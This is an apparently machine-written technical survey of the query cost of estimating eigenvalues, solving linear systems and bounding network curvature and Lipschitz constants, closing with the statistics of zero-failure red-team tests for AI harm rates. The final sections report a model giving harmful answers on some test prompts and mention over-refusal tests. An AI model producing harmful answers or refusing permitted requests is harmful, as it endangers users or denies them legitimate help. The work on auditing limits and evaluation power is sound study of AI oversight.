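An entry query returns one number from the matrix M. Such queries are nearly useless for arbitrary matrices, because one enormous entry could be surrounded by about d² zeros, and the auditor would have to read a constant fraction of the entries to find it. *Locally Approximating the Top Eigenvector of Bounded Entry Matrices* (Menand and Waingarten, 2026) therefore assumes that every entry lies between −1 and 1. All eigenvalues then lie between −d and d, and the auditor accepts an error of εd. This error can exceed the largest eigenvalue itself. For example, a symmetric matrix of random signs with d = 10⁶ has a largest eigenvalue of about 2,000, while ε = 0.01 allows an error of 10,000, so the auditor could answer "zero" without reading any entries.

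On this scale, estimating the eigenvalue alone requires reading relatively few entries. An algorithm by Swartworth and Woodruff picks about 1/ε² positions at random, reads the entries where those rows and columns cross, and rescales the eigenvalues of this small matrix. It reads about 1/ε⁴ entries, apart from logarithmic factors, however large d is. With ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁸ entries out of 10¹². No method that fixes its queries in advance has a slower growth rate.

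A number obtained this way comes without a witness. Finding the natural witness, a vector whose Rayleigh quotient is at least λ₁ − εd, takes many more queries. Menand and Waingarten prove that any algorithm that succeeds with 99% probability must read Ω(d/ε²) entries, for ε between 1/√d and 1. Bhattacharjee, Musco and Rutkowski (2026), in *Sublinear Time Eigenvector Approximation via Column Sampling*, independently found the same bound under the stricter requirement that the vector's residual be at most εd. In the example above, d/ε² is 10¹⁰, or one entry in every hundred. A simple method nearly matches this bound. It reads about d/ε² random entries, scales them up, sets all other entries to zero, and computes the top eigenvector of the resulting sparse matrix.

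The proof of the lower bound turns the eigenvector problem into guessing a coin's bias. If a coin shows +1 or −1 with an average of either ε or −ε, the two-hypothesis argument shows that finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The hard matrices contain d such problems, built from a hidden list x of d random signs. Each off-diagonal entry, in row i and column j, is a random sign with average 2ε·xᵢxⱼ, so it is more likely to be +1 if xᵢ and xⱼ agree and −1 if they differ. The hidden pattern contributes an eigenvalue of about 2εd, and the random noise only about 2√d. When ε is well above 1/√d, a vector with nearly the largest Rayleigh quotient must therefore match the signs of x in most positions, or match their opposites.

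Suppose someone has a coin of unknown bias and a method that finds the eigenvector from T entries. They pick a random position ℓ, choose the signs at all other positions themselves, and use the coin in place of the sign at ℓ. Each entry in row or column ℓ then takes one toss to generate, and the other entries take none. Because ℓ is random and hidden from the method, only about 2T/d of the queries need a toss on average. The method's output is correct in most positions, so it is probably correct at ℓ, which reveals the coin's bias. Finding that bias takes at least on the order of 1/ε² tosses, so 2T/d must be at least of that order, and T at least of order d/ε².

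Estimating the eigenvalue avoids the factor d because all the evidence bears on one number, whereas the eigenvector requires a separate answer for each position. The gap closes as ε shrinks to 1/√d, where 1/ε⁴ for the eigenvalue and d/ε² for the eigenvector both equal d², the number of entries in the matrix. Matrices without negative eigenvalues are easier, and about d/ε entries are enough to find a witness.

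Once the auditor has a candidate vector, checking it takes few queries. Menand and Waingarten estimate its Rayleigh quotient by sampling, and the number of queries depends on ε and δ but not on d. The auditor can therefore run the search about log(1/δ) times and keep the best candidate.

### Reading every entry

After reading all d² entries, the auditor needs no more queries, only computing time. That time depends on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest number for which a program can multiply two d × d matrices in about d^ω arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method takes d³. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In late November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY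 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found the lower bound more surprising, since he had not expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, which is still open. The value 9/4 replaces the 2.37 in the estimate by Braverman and colleagues.

Matrix inversion has the same exponent as matrix multiplication, and once an inverse is computed, further precision takes little extra computation. Let s be a number slightly above λ₁. The matrix (sI − M)⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as M, with eigenvalues 1/(s − λᵢ). If s is closer to λ₁ than λ₂ is, this inverse stretches the top eigenvector at least twice as much as any other. Each step of the power method on the inverse then divides the error of the Rayleigh quotient by about four and takes about d² operations. The total is about d^ω + d² log(1/ε) operations, with ε again a fraction of λ₁. Finding a suitable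 s takes extra inversions, and a smaller eigengap requires more of them.

With inversion, each further decimal digit takes fewer than two more steps, while with the Lanczos method it roughly triples the number of matrix-vector products. For d = 10⁶, d^2.25 is about 3 × 10¹³ operations, as many as 32 matrix-vector products with a dense matrix. By that count, inversion starts to take fewer operations than Lanczos at quite coarse precision. But the count ignores constant factors, and ordinary software inverts matrices in about d³ operations, as many as a million such products. The lower bound on ω also applies to matrix multiplication and does not show that estimating one eigenvalue must take d^ω operations.

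### Queries in product form

Some matrices are so large that even a single vector is too long to write down. In quantum information theory, for example, the dimension d is often r^q, and a program can efficiently multiply M only by vectors in product form. Such a vector is built from q lists of r numbers, and each entry is the product of one number from each list. With r = 2 and q = 20, 40 numbers describe a vector with about a million entries.

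Meyer, Swartworth and Woodruff (2025), in *Understanding the Kronecker Matrix-Vector Complexity of Linear Algebra*, prove that under this restriction, even estimating λ₁ to within 50% with probability 2/3 takes at least Cᵠ products, where C is a constant greater than 1. With unrestricted vectors, Kuczyński and Woźniakowski's bound gives 7 products for the same task when d = 10⁶.

In the hard matrices, the top eigenvector is a random vector in product form, hidden in noise. A query's squared overlap with it is the product of q squared overlaps, one for each list. When r = 2, each of these is the squared cosine of a random angle, which has an average of ½ but a typical value (the geometric mean) of only ¼. Over 20 lists, the average squared overlap is about one in a million, the same as for an unrestricted random vector, while the typical squared overlap is about one in a trillion. A few queries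 with unusually large overlaps account for nearly all of the average, so an auditor with a realistic number of queries will probably fail to detect the eigenvector.

The theorem does not rule out every possible method, because it does not cover algorithms whose query vectors are exponentially close to being linearly dependent. Meyer and colleagues know of no existing algorithm of that kind.

The paper also studies a task with no ε, deciding whether M is zero. If the short lists contain Gaussian random numbers, one query is enough with probability 1. If the lists can contain only +1 and −1, the auditor needs on the order of 2^q queries, about a million in the example. Two random sign lists of length 2 are perpendicular half the time, and a query detects a hidden product vector only if none of the 20 pairs of lists is perpendicular. For vectors without the product restriction, random signs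 work about as well as Gaussian numbers.

### Quantum queries

The standard quantum version of the problem is called phase estimation. The hidden object is a unitary operation U, a reversible transformation of quantum states whose eigenvalues have the form e^(iθ). The auditor has one eigenstate of U (the quantum counterpart of an eigenvector) and wants its angle θ to within ε radians. Each application of U or its inverse is one query. A symmetric matrix H with eigenvalues between 0 and 2π can be encoded as U = e^(iH). The angles are then the eigenvalues of H, so ε is the absolute error in an eigenvalue.

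Kitaev's 1995 algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε queries. Applying U k times multiplies the angle by k, so two angles that differ by ε are easy to tell apart once k is about 1/ε. Simpler quantum methods repeat a short measurement and average the results, so their cost follows the sampling law. Zhang, Wu and Yuan (2025), in *Heisenberg-Limited Quantum Eigenvalue Estimation for Non-normal Matrices*, give an accuracy of 1/√m for m such measurements and 1/m for the fully quantum method, which needs much longer uninterrupted computations. No algorithm can improve on 1/ε, because each application of U increases the distance between the states for two angles that differ by ε by at most about ε.

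Running Kitaev's algorithm about log(1/δ) times and taking the median reduces the failure probability to δ, for a total of log(1/δ)/ε queries. Mande and de Wolf, in *Tight Bounds for Quantum Phase Estimation and Related Problems*, prove that phase estimation needs the full factor of log(1/δ). Quantum search through N items needs only the square root of that factor, for a total of √(N·log(1/δ)) queries.

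The proof again uses polynomials. If an algorithm makes C queries, the probability that it gives a particular answer is a trigonometric polynomial in θ of degree at most 2C, a sum of waves that complete at most 2C cycles around the circle. An accurate estimator can tell θ = 0 from any angle more than 3ε away, so its probability of answering "zero" must be at least 1 − δ at θ = 0 and at most δ everywhere beyond 3ε. Waves with too few cycles cannot add up to such a narrow spike, and a known limit on the growth of these polynomials implies that C must be at least of order log(1/δ)/ε. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the leading term in the number of queries, compared with a 38% increase for the Lanczos method at d = 10⁶.

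Phase estimation assumes that the auditor already has the right eigenstate. Mande and de Wolf show that an auditor without one needs about √d/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, to find the largest angle of a d-dimensional U. A starting state with overlap γ with the top eigenstate lowers this to about 1/(γε), if the auditor has on the order of 1/γ² copies of it. Having far fewer copies gives no significant advantage over having none.

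For d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, √d/ε is ten million, far more than the 602 Lanczos products at the same nominal precision. These counts are not directly comparable, because a classical product returns a million exact numbers, whereas a quantum query leaves a state from which measurement extracts very little. But a quantum computer may be able to apply U without handling vectors of length d.

### Estimating every eigenvalue

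An auditor who can again use ordinary matrix-vector products may want the whole spectrum, the list of all d eigenvalues. *Spectral Density Estimation for Normal Matrices* (Musco, Musco and colleagues, 2026) measures the error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the estimated eigenvalues must move to match the true ones. For large matrices, O(1/ε) products are enough to keep this error within ε‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

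For a symmetric matrix M, the method multiplies a random vector b of length 1 by the Chebyshev polynomials of M, using one matrix-vector product per degree. The inner product of each result with b is the average of that polynomial over the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of b along the eigenvectors. The first m of these averages determine the weighted spectrum to within about 1/m. Because b is random, the weights are nearly even, but the remaining unevenness causes an error of order (log m)/√d that further products do not remove.

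The matching lower bound of Ω(1/ε) holds because m adaptive queries to a suitably randomized matrix reveal little more than the sums of the first 4m powers of the eigenvalues, and two spectra can agree on all of these sums yet lie a distance of order 1/m apart. The bound applies when ε is at least of order d^(−1/6), which is about 0.1 for d = 10⁶, ignoring constants. Earlier results cover ε near 1/d, and the range in between remains open.

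The 1/ε law for the whole spectrum and the 1/√ε law for λ₁ concern different errors, so neither result implies the other. If an estimate of a million eigenvalues misplaces only the largest, by the full width of the spectrum, the average error rises by about one millionth of that width. An auditor could therefore have an estimate of the spectrum that is very accurate on average but gives no useful bound on λ₁.

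### Solving a linear system

Here the auditor knows a vector b and wants a vector x with Mx = b. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* measures precision by the residual, Mx − b, whose length must be at most ε times the length of b. The difficulty depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which M stretches any vector. If κ = 1, M stretches every vector by the same factor, and a large κ means that it stretches some vectors much more than others.

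If the auditor can multiply by both M and its transpose (M with its rows and columns swapped), the conjugate gradient method needs about κ·ln(1/ε) products. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* proves that any randomized, adaptive algorithm needs at least about a quarter as many to succeed with probability 5/6 in every case. For κ = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is roughly 13,800 products for conjugate gradient and a lower bound of 3,450. Tightening ε to 10⁻¹² only doubles both numbers. For symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, √κ replaces κ in both bounds.

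Extra precision takes few additional products here because κ keeps the eigenvalues of such a symmetric matrix a fixed distance from zero, where 1/x is unbounded. The error of the polynomials that approximate 1/x therefore shrinks by a constant factor with every few products. For the largest eigenvalue, ε itself sets the relevant distance, so the rate of improvement slows as ε gets smaller. The lower bound holds because an auditor who could solve linear systems quickly could also estimate the sum of the eigenvalues of M⁻¹ quickly, which is impossible because 1/x has no good low-degree polynomial approximation.

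Anyone can also check a proposed solution x without a separate witness, by multiplying it by M once and comparing the result with b. This check has no failure probability.

Without access to the transpose, getting the residual down to half the length of b takes at least d/2 matrix-vector products, and getting it down to 0.2/√d takes all d, even when κ = 1. Access to the matrix's entries can reduce the work when k unusually large stretching factors account for most of κ. Any method that uses only matrix-vector products needs at least on the order of k of them, or d²k operations for a dense matrix, whereas methods that read the entries replace this term with about k³. For d = 10⁶ and k = 1,000, that reduces the term from 10¹⁵ to 10⁹. Both kinds of method also need about d² times log(1/ε) times the condition number without those k factors.

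### Deciding whether a system is stable

For properties with a yes-or-no answer, the margin plays the role of ε. Engineers model many systems near equilibrium with the equation dx/dt = Mx, where x is the state. Every trajectory decays to zero exactly when all eigenvalues of M have negative real parts. Fitzsimmons, Serry and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum query complexity of Hurwitz stability testing*, ask how many quantum queries it takes to decide whether this condition holds. They scale M so that it lengthens no vector, and each query applies a unitary operation that contains M as one block.

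The margin ν is a known lower bound on the size of the smallest change to M that would put an eigenvalue on the stability boundary, where its real part is zero. Without such a bound, no fixed number of queries is enough for all matrices of a given size. If the description of M is inexact and its error is as large as the margin, it can fit both a stable and an unstable matrix, and then no number of queries will help.

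Any quantum algorithm needs Ω(√d/ν) queries. The hard case is a diagonal matrix whose entries are all −ν, except possibly one that is +ν. Searching for one special position among d takes a quantum computer about √d steps, and the small difference between −ν and +ν multiplies this by 1/ν. For normal matrices, which include all symmetric ones, Fitzsimmons and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this bound up to a factor of log d.

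For other matrices their algorithm needs about √d/ν² queries, apart from logarithmic factors, and it is not known whether the second factor of 1/ν is necessary. Such a matrix can have a small ν even when its eigenvalues are well clear of the boundary. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with −0.1 in both diagonal positions, 0.9 above the diagonal and 0 below has both eigenvalues at −0.1. Changing the 0 to about 0.011 moves one of them to zero, so ν is at most about 0.011.

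The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, and its query counts assume a fixed failure probability unless δ appears.

| Access | Quantity | Meaning of ε | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-vector products | Largest eigenvalue | fraction of λ₁ | log d/√ε, at most d |
| Single entries, each at most 1 in size | Largest eigenvalue | error of εd | 1/ε⁴ |
| Single entries, each at most 1 in size | Top eigenvector | Rayleigh quotient within εd of λ₁ | d/ε² |
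| All entries | Largest eigenvalue | fraction of λ₁ | d^(9/4) + d² log(1/ε) operations |
| Product-form vectors, d = r^q | Largest eigenvalue | fraction of λ₁, fixed at ½ | at least Cᵠ |
| Quantum, eigenstate supplied | Its angle | radians | log(1/δ)/ε |
| Quantum, no eigenstate | Largest angle | radians | √d/ε |
| Matrix-vector products | All eigenvalues | average error as a fraction of ‖M‖ | 1/ε |
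| Products with M and its transpose | Solution of Mx = b | residual as a fraction of the length of b | κ log(1/ε) |
| Quantum, M scaled to norm at most 1 | Stability | none; margin ν instead | between √d/ν and √d/ν² |

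## Applying eigenvalue bounds to the curvature and sensitivity of a trained network

Two properties of a neural network lead to eigenvalue problems. They are the curvature of its loss (the number that training tries to reduce) and its sensitivity, meaning how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. The matrix results apply almost directly to curvature. For sensitivity, they apply to each layer separately, and multiplying the layers' bounds together loosens the final bound far more than any error in the individual bounds does.

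### Curvature through Hessian-vector products

Let L(θ) be the loss of a network with d parameters θ. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian H is the symmetric d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Its largest eigenvalue, the network's "sharpness", is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. For a small language model with 168 million parameters, H has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries and would fill more than 100 petabytes.

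A program can compute Hv without forming H. It computes the gradient, takes the inner product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to θ:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v).

This works because v is constant, so the derivative of Σ vᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ with respect to θⱼ is exactly entry j of Hv. According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), computing Hv takes two backpropagation passes and memory proportional to d. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million parameters, computing the product over 128 images takes about five seconds on an ordinary processor.

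Large language models make this harder. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that fast attention software such as FlashAttention usually lacks the second derivatives the method needs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, get around this by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

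Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / (2h).

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences with step size h takes two gradient computations, but the result is no longer exact. A large h adds error from changes in the curvature, while a small h magnifies rounding errors. At the best h, the error is typically about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. Granziol and Juarev show that such errors partly average out over a Lanczos run if they are independent and unbiased. But the error from the step size is systematic, so extra products may not remove it.

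### Measurements on language models

The Kuczyński–Woźniakowski bound for the Lanczos method gives a number of Hessian-vector products that is enough for any Hessian of a given size. The Hessian of a trained network usually has negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones, so the error ε is measured here as a fraction of the distance between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the bound gives 74 products for 168 million parameters, 87 for 32 billion and 90 for 120 billion. Granziol and Juarev needed 22 seconds per product on a 32-billion-parameter model, using eight GPUs and a batch size of 80, so the whole estimate would take about half an hour.

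In May 2025, Granziol noted in *HessFormer* that nobody had published the full Hessian spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev have since run 10 Lanczos steps on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. With 10 steps, the worst-case bound on the error in the largest eigenvalue is 88% of the spectrum's width, although the actual error may be much smaller.

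Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, computed many more products on the smaller, 168-million-parameter model: 1,200 per run, each evaluated on 10 million tokens of text. By the same bound, that would determine the largest eigenvalue to within about 0.004% of the width. They needed that many because they also wanted the rest of the spectrum. Their rule of thumb is that m products resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², which is the same 1/√ε law.

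Memory was the main constraint. The short-recurrence form of the Lanczos method lost accuracy after about 100 steps, so the run stored all 1,200 vectors and repeatedly reorthogonalized them. The vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. The same run on a model with 120 billion parameters would need more than 500 terabytes.

All of these figures describe the Hessian for the sampled text. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, which is reassuring but not a guarantee. For a fixed direction v, the curvature vᵀHv is an average over examples, so its sampling error falls only as the inverse square root of their number. If an auditor wants the certificate to cover the whole distribution of text, and sampling error is the limiting factor, tightening ε tenfold requires about three times as many products, each over about a hundred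 times as much text.

Kalra and colleagues estimate curvature without Hessian-vector products. They measure how far the model can move along its next training update before the loss starts to rise, and convert that distance into a "critical sharpness". This takes five or six forward passes, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. For plain gradient descent on a nearly quadratic loss, critical sharpness is the Hessian's Rayleigh quotient along the gradient, so it gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, but no upper bound. In one experiment on small networks, critical sharpness stayed nearly flat early in training while λ₁ was rising.

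Measuring one layer at a time also gives only a lower limit. Ignoring the interactions between layers can change the Hessian drastically. In Granziol and Juarev's test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ignoring them produced an average relative error of 94% in the products.

### Bounding sensitivity layer by layer

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

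holds for all inputs x and y. It is the most the output can move per unit change of input. For a linear layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M, this constant is the spectral norm ‖M‖, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate it with the power method and obtain each product MᵀMx as the gradient of ½‖Mx‖². The Lanczos method can use the same products.

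Between linear layers, networks apply simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the distance between two points. For a network with K linear layers, it follows that

L ≤ ‖M₁‖ · ‖M₂‖ · … · ‖M_K‖.

If an auditor certifies the spectral norm of each of 100 layers to within 1%, the product of the 100 upper limits can be too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7. Keeping the total error near 1% requires a precision of about 0.01% per layer, which is a hundred times finer and so takes about ten times as many matrix-vector products by the 1/√ε law. For layers 4,096 numbers wide, and 99% confidence that all 100 limits hold, the Lanczos bound gives 50 matrix-vector products with MᵀM per layer at 1% precision and 491 at 0.01%. In general, a total precision of ε over K layers takes on the order of K^1.5/√ε matrix-vector products across all layers, ignoring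 logarithmic factors.

One GPU can quickly compute even 491 products per layer, but they would only determine the product of the norms more precisely, and that product can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. The two are equal only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. ReLU can zero some components of a vector but cannot rotate it freely, so it can improve the alignment only a little. Scaman and Virmaux show that for randomly chosen directions in a wide layer, the best achievable alignment is about 1/π. If each layer also has one dominant direction, the product bound is too high by a factor of about π at every activation layer, which compounds to about 100 for five linear layers and 10⁴⁹ for a hundred. Scaman and Virmaux treat this as an idealized case, since real layers are neither random nor dominated by one direction.

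Certified Lipschitz bounds can become very large for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Standard attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the scaling inside attention, removed the normalization layers and limited the weight norms throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a certified bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary baseline. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match the baseline, the certified bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

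The upper limit of 10²⁶⁴ is valid, but it provides almost no information about the network. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, far below the worst case. Smaller limits can be informative. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with limits of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower limit kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes to the images. Methods that certify robustness around particular inputs, covered in a later section, can give much tighter limits than a global product.

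### Why the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute

An auditor who has all the weights might hope to skip the product bound and compute the exact constant. A network with one hidden layer shows where the difficulty lies. Let

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

At any input, the gradient of f is the sum of the vectors aᵢ whose ReLU is switched on. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest value of ‖As‖, where A has the vectors aᵢ as columns and s ranges over all vectors of n zeros and ones. If s could be any vector of Euclidean length √n, the maximum would be √n·‖A‖, which is the product bound and can be computed by solving an ordinary eigenvalue problem. Restricting s to zeros and ones turns the problem into a search through 2ⁿ combinations.

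Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, rule out even polynomial-time estimates within a factor nearly proportional to the size of the network, for two common ways of measuring distance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that with three layers of weights, estimating the constant within any factor is NP-hard, because it is already hard to tell whether the constant is zero. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that even when a deep network takes a single number as input, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the constant within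 a factor of 22/21 (about 5%) unless P = NP.

The one-hidden-layer network above is easier, since it is convex and all its output weights are positive. Known methods estimate its Lipschitz constant to within a fraction ε in time that grows as (1/ε)^O(k), where k is the number of inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that if the exponential time hypothesis (a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP) is true, the exponent must grow with k, at least roughly as k/log k for deterministic methods. The exponent of 1/ε for estimating the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is ½ in every dimension.

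### From matrices to the oversight of AI systems

Braverman and colleagues prove their eigenvalue lower bound for hidden matrices and do not discuss AI oversight. The idea that overseeing an AI system must take more work as the required precision rises, whatever method the auditor uses, is an analogy to their result, not a consequence of it.

The analogy is attractive because the theorem covers adaptive, randomized auditors and does not depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. A similar theorem about AI behaviour would rule out every future auditing technique of the type it covered.

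But the proof assumes that the auditor can learn about H only through matrix-vector products. An auditor who computes Hessian-vector products normally has the network's weights, which together with the data determine H, so the auditor is limited only by computing time. The query bound therefore does not rule out a faster method that uses the weights directly. For auditors with full access to the weights and data, the available hardness results are like those for the Lipschitz constant and, unlike the query bound, rest on unproved assumptions.

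An auditor can recover the whole matrix M from d queries because matrix-vector products are linear, meaning that M(v + w) = Mv + Mw. A chatbot's answers to two prompts do not determine its answer to a third, so the auditor cannot learn everything about its behaviour from any comparable number of prompts. Its answers also carry sampling noise, which exact matrix-vector products do not, so the 1/√ε law is too optimistic as a guide to behavioural testing.

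The theorem's hard matrices are random, and trained networks have more structure. At small and medium batch sizes, Meterez and colleagues often found about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a long power-law tail. The lower bound does not show that matrices like these are hard. An auditor can sometimes roughly estimate the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, from the training settings without computing any matrix-vector products, though the estimate is not a certificate. This is possible because training with large batches tends to push λ₁ of the relevant Hessian to a threshold that depends on the learning rate η, the size of each training step. For plain gradient descent, the threshold is 2/η.

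This dependence on the learning rate also suggests that sharpness may be a poor guide to a model's behavior. Kalra and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether models with lower sharpness perform better on new data. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of fine-tuning language models through small added matrices. At the start of fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue for some methods was up to 100 times that for the standard method. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, the final accuracies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems differed by at most 0.84 percentage points.

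Sharpness can change without any change in the network's behaviour. If two consecutive layers have a ReLU between them, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the second layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the output the same for every input. But the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights becomes a million times larger. Larger factors can make λ₁ arbitrarily large, so even an exact value of λ₁ cannot by itself bound how often a model gives harmful answers.

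## What a test with no observed failures establishes

A test in which every answer is harmless gives an upper limit on the failure rate p, but does not prove that p is zero. The limit follows because a high rate would make that result improbable.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent requests has probability p of producing a harmful answer, all n answers are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the upper limit

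p_U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A model with a failure rate above p_U would produce a clean run with probability less than δ. So if an auditor certifies p ≤ p_U only after a clean run, a model that violates the limit has less than a δ chance of being certified. When n is large, p_U is about ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is 2.996, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which is the rule of three. At 99% it is about 4.6/n. Kaur credits the rule of three to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

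The guarantee describes how often the procedure errs. It does not mean this particular model has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

A zero-failure test can also reject a model that satisfies the claim, as the earlier example with a failure rate of 0.0009 showed. Certifying p ≤ 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 2,995 answers without a failure. A model needs a failure rate of about 0.000075, roughly one-thirteenth of the claimed limit, to have an 80% chance of passing.

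### Tests with some failures

An auditor can plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives limits for any number of failures k in n independent trials. The upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more would:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = δ/2

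Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) · p_L^i · (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = δ/2

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. For k = 0 the lower limit is zero. An auditor who needs only an upper limit replaces δ/2 with δ in the first equation. For k = 0 this gives the zero-failure formula again. The interval is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are few.

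The table shows what tolerating failures costs at 95% confidence, and how it helps a model whose true rate is half the limit.

| Failures allowed | Upper limit, roughly | Prompts to certify p ≤ 0.001 | Chance that a model with p = 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 12 | 19.4/n | about 19,440 | 82% |

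The auditor has to choose a row before starting the test. An auditor who plans for zero failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 prompts gets two chances to pass a bad model, so the probability of wrongly passing it is above 5%.

Kaur applies the interval to a result Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude 2 model. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

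### Eight red-team suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The suites range from XSTest, with 250 prompts, to a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

A test with no observed failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, however many prompts it uses. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful answers, it is 0.14%, or one in 701. Kaur points out that developers could publish such limits at no extra cost.

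The comparison uses only the number of prompts in each suite, together with assumed harm rates. It also combines different kinds of tests. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful answers.

### How much a clean result should change an opinion

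A regulator may already have an opinion about a model and want to know how far a clean result should shift it. Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is a smaller value rp. A clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the first and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second, so it multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

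Kaur mostly sets r to ½, because claims to have halved a harm are common in safety reports. With p = 0.001 and 520 prompts, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44% after seeing no failures.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move these odds within a fixed budget. A set of fixed prompts reaches its ceiling toward safety when no answer is harmful. Rescoring or aggregating the same answers cannot raise the ceiling, because processing data adds no information about its source.

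How small Λ₀ needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the prior odds of the higher rate are O₀. A decision-maker who minimizes expected loss will deploy only if Λ₀ is at most τ = 1/(L·O₀). With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. A clean run then justifies deployment only if it includes at least 915 prompts at p = 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% or 92,097 at 0.01%.

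Turning this calculation round gives what Kaur calls the impossibility boundary. If N is the largest number of prompts anyone can afford, a clean run cannot reach τ for harm rates below about

p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

For N = 100,000 and r = ½, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ if the evidence has to halve the odds, and 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ if it has to cut them by a factor of 100. Kaur assumes the value of N. A developer that could run and grade ten million prompts would lower both boundaries by a factor of 100.

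Kaur also finds that, for 520 prompts and harm rates above 0.13%, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At p = 1%, for example, the higher hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers and the lower one between two and three. One harmful answer is fewer than either predicts, so it also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than a clean run does. Below 0.13%, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and it favours the higher rate.

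### Tests that separate safe from unsafe models

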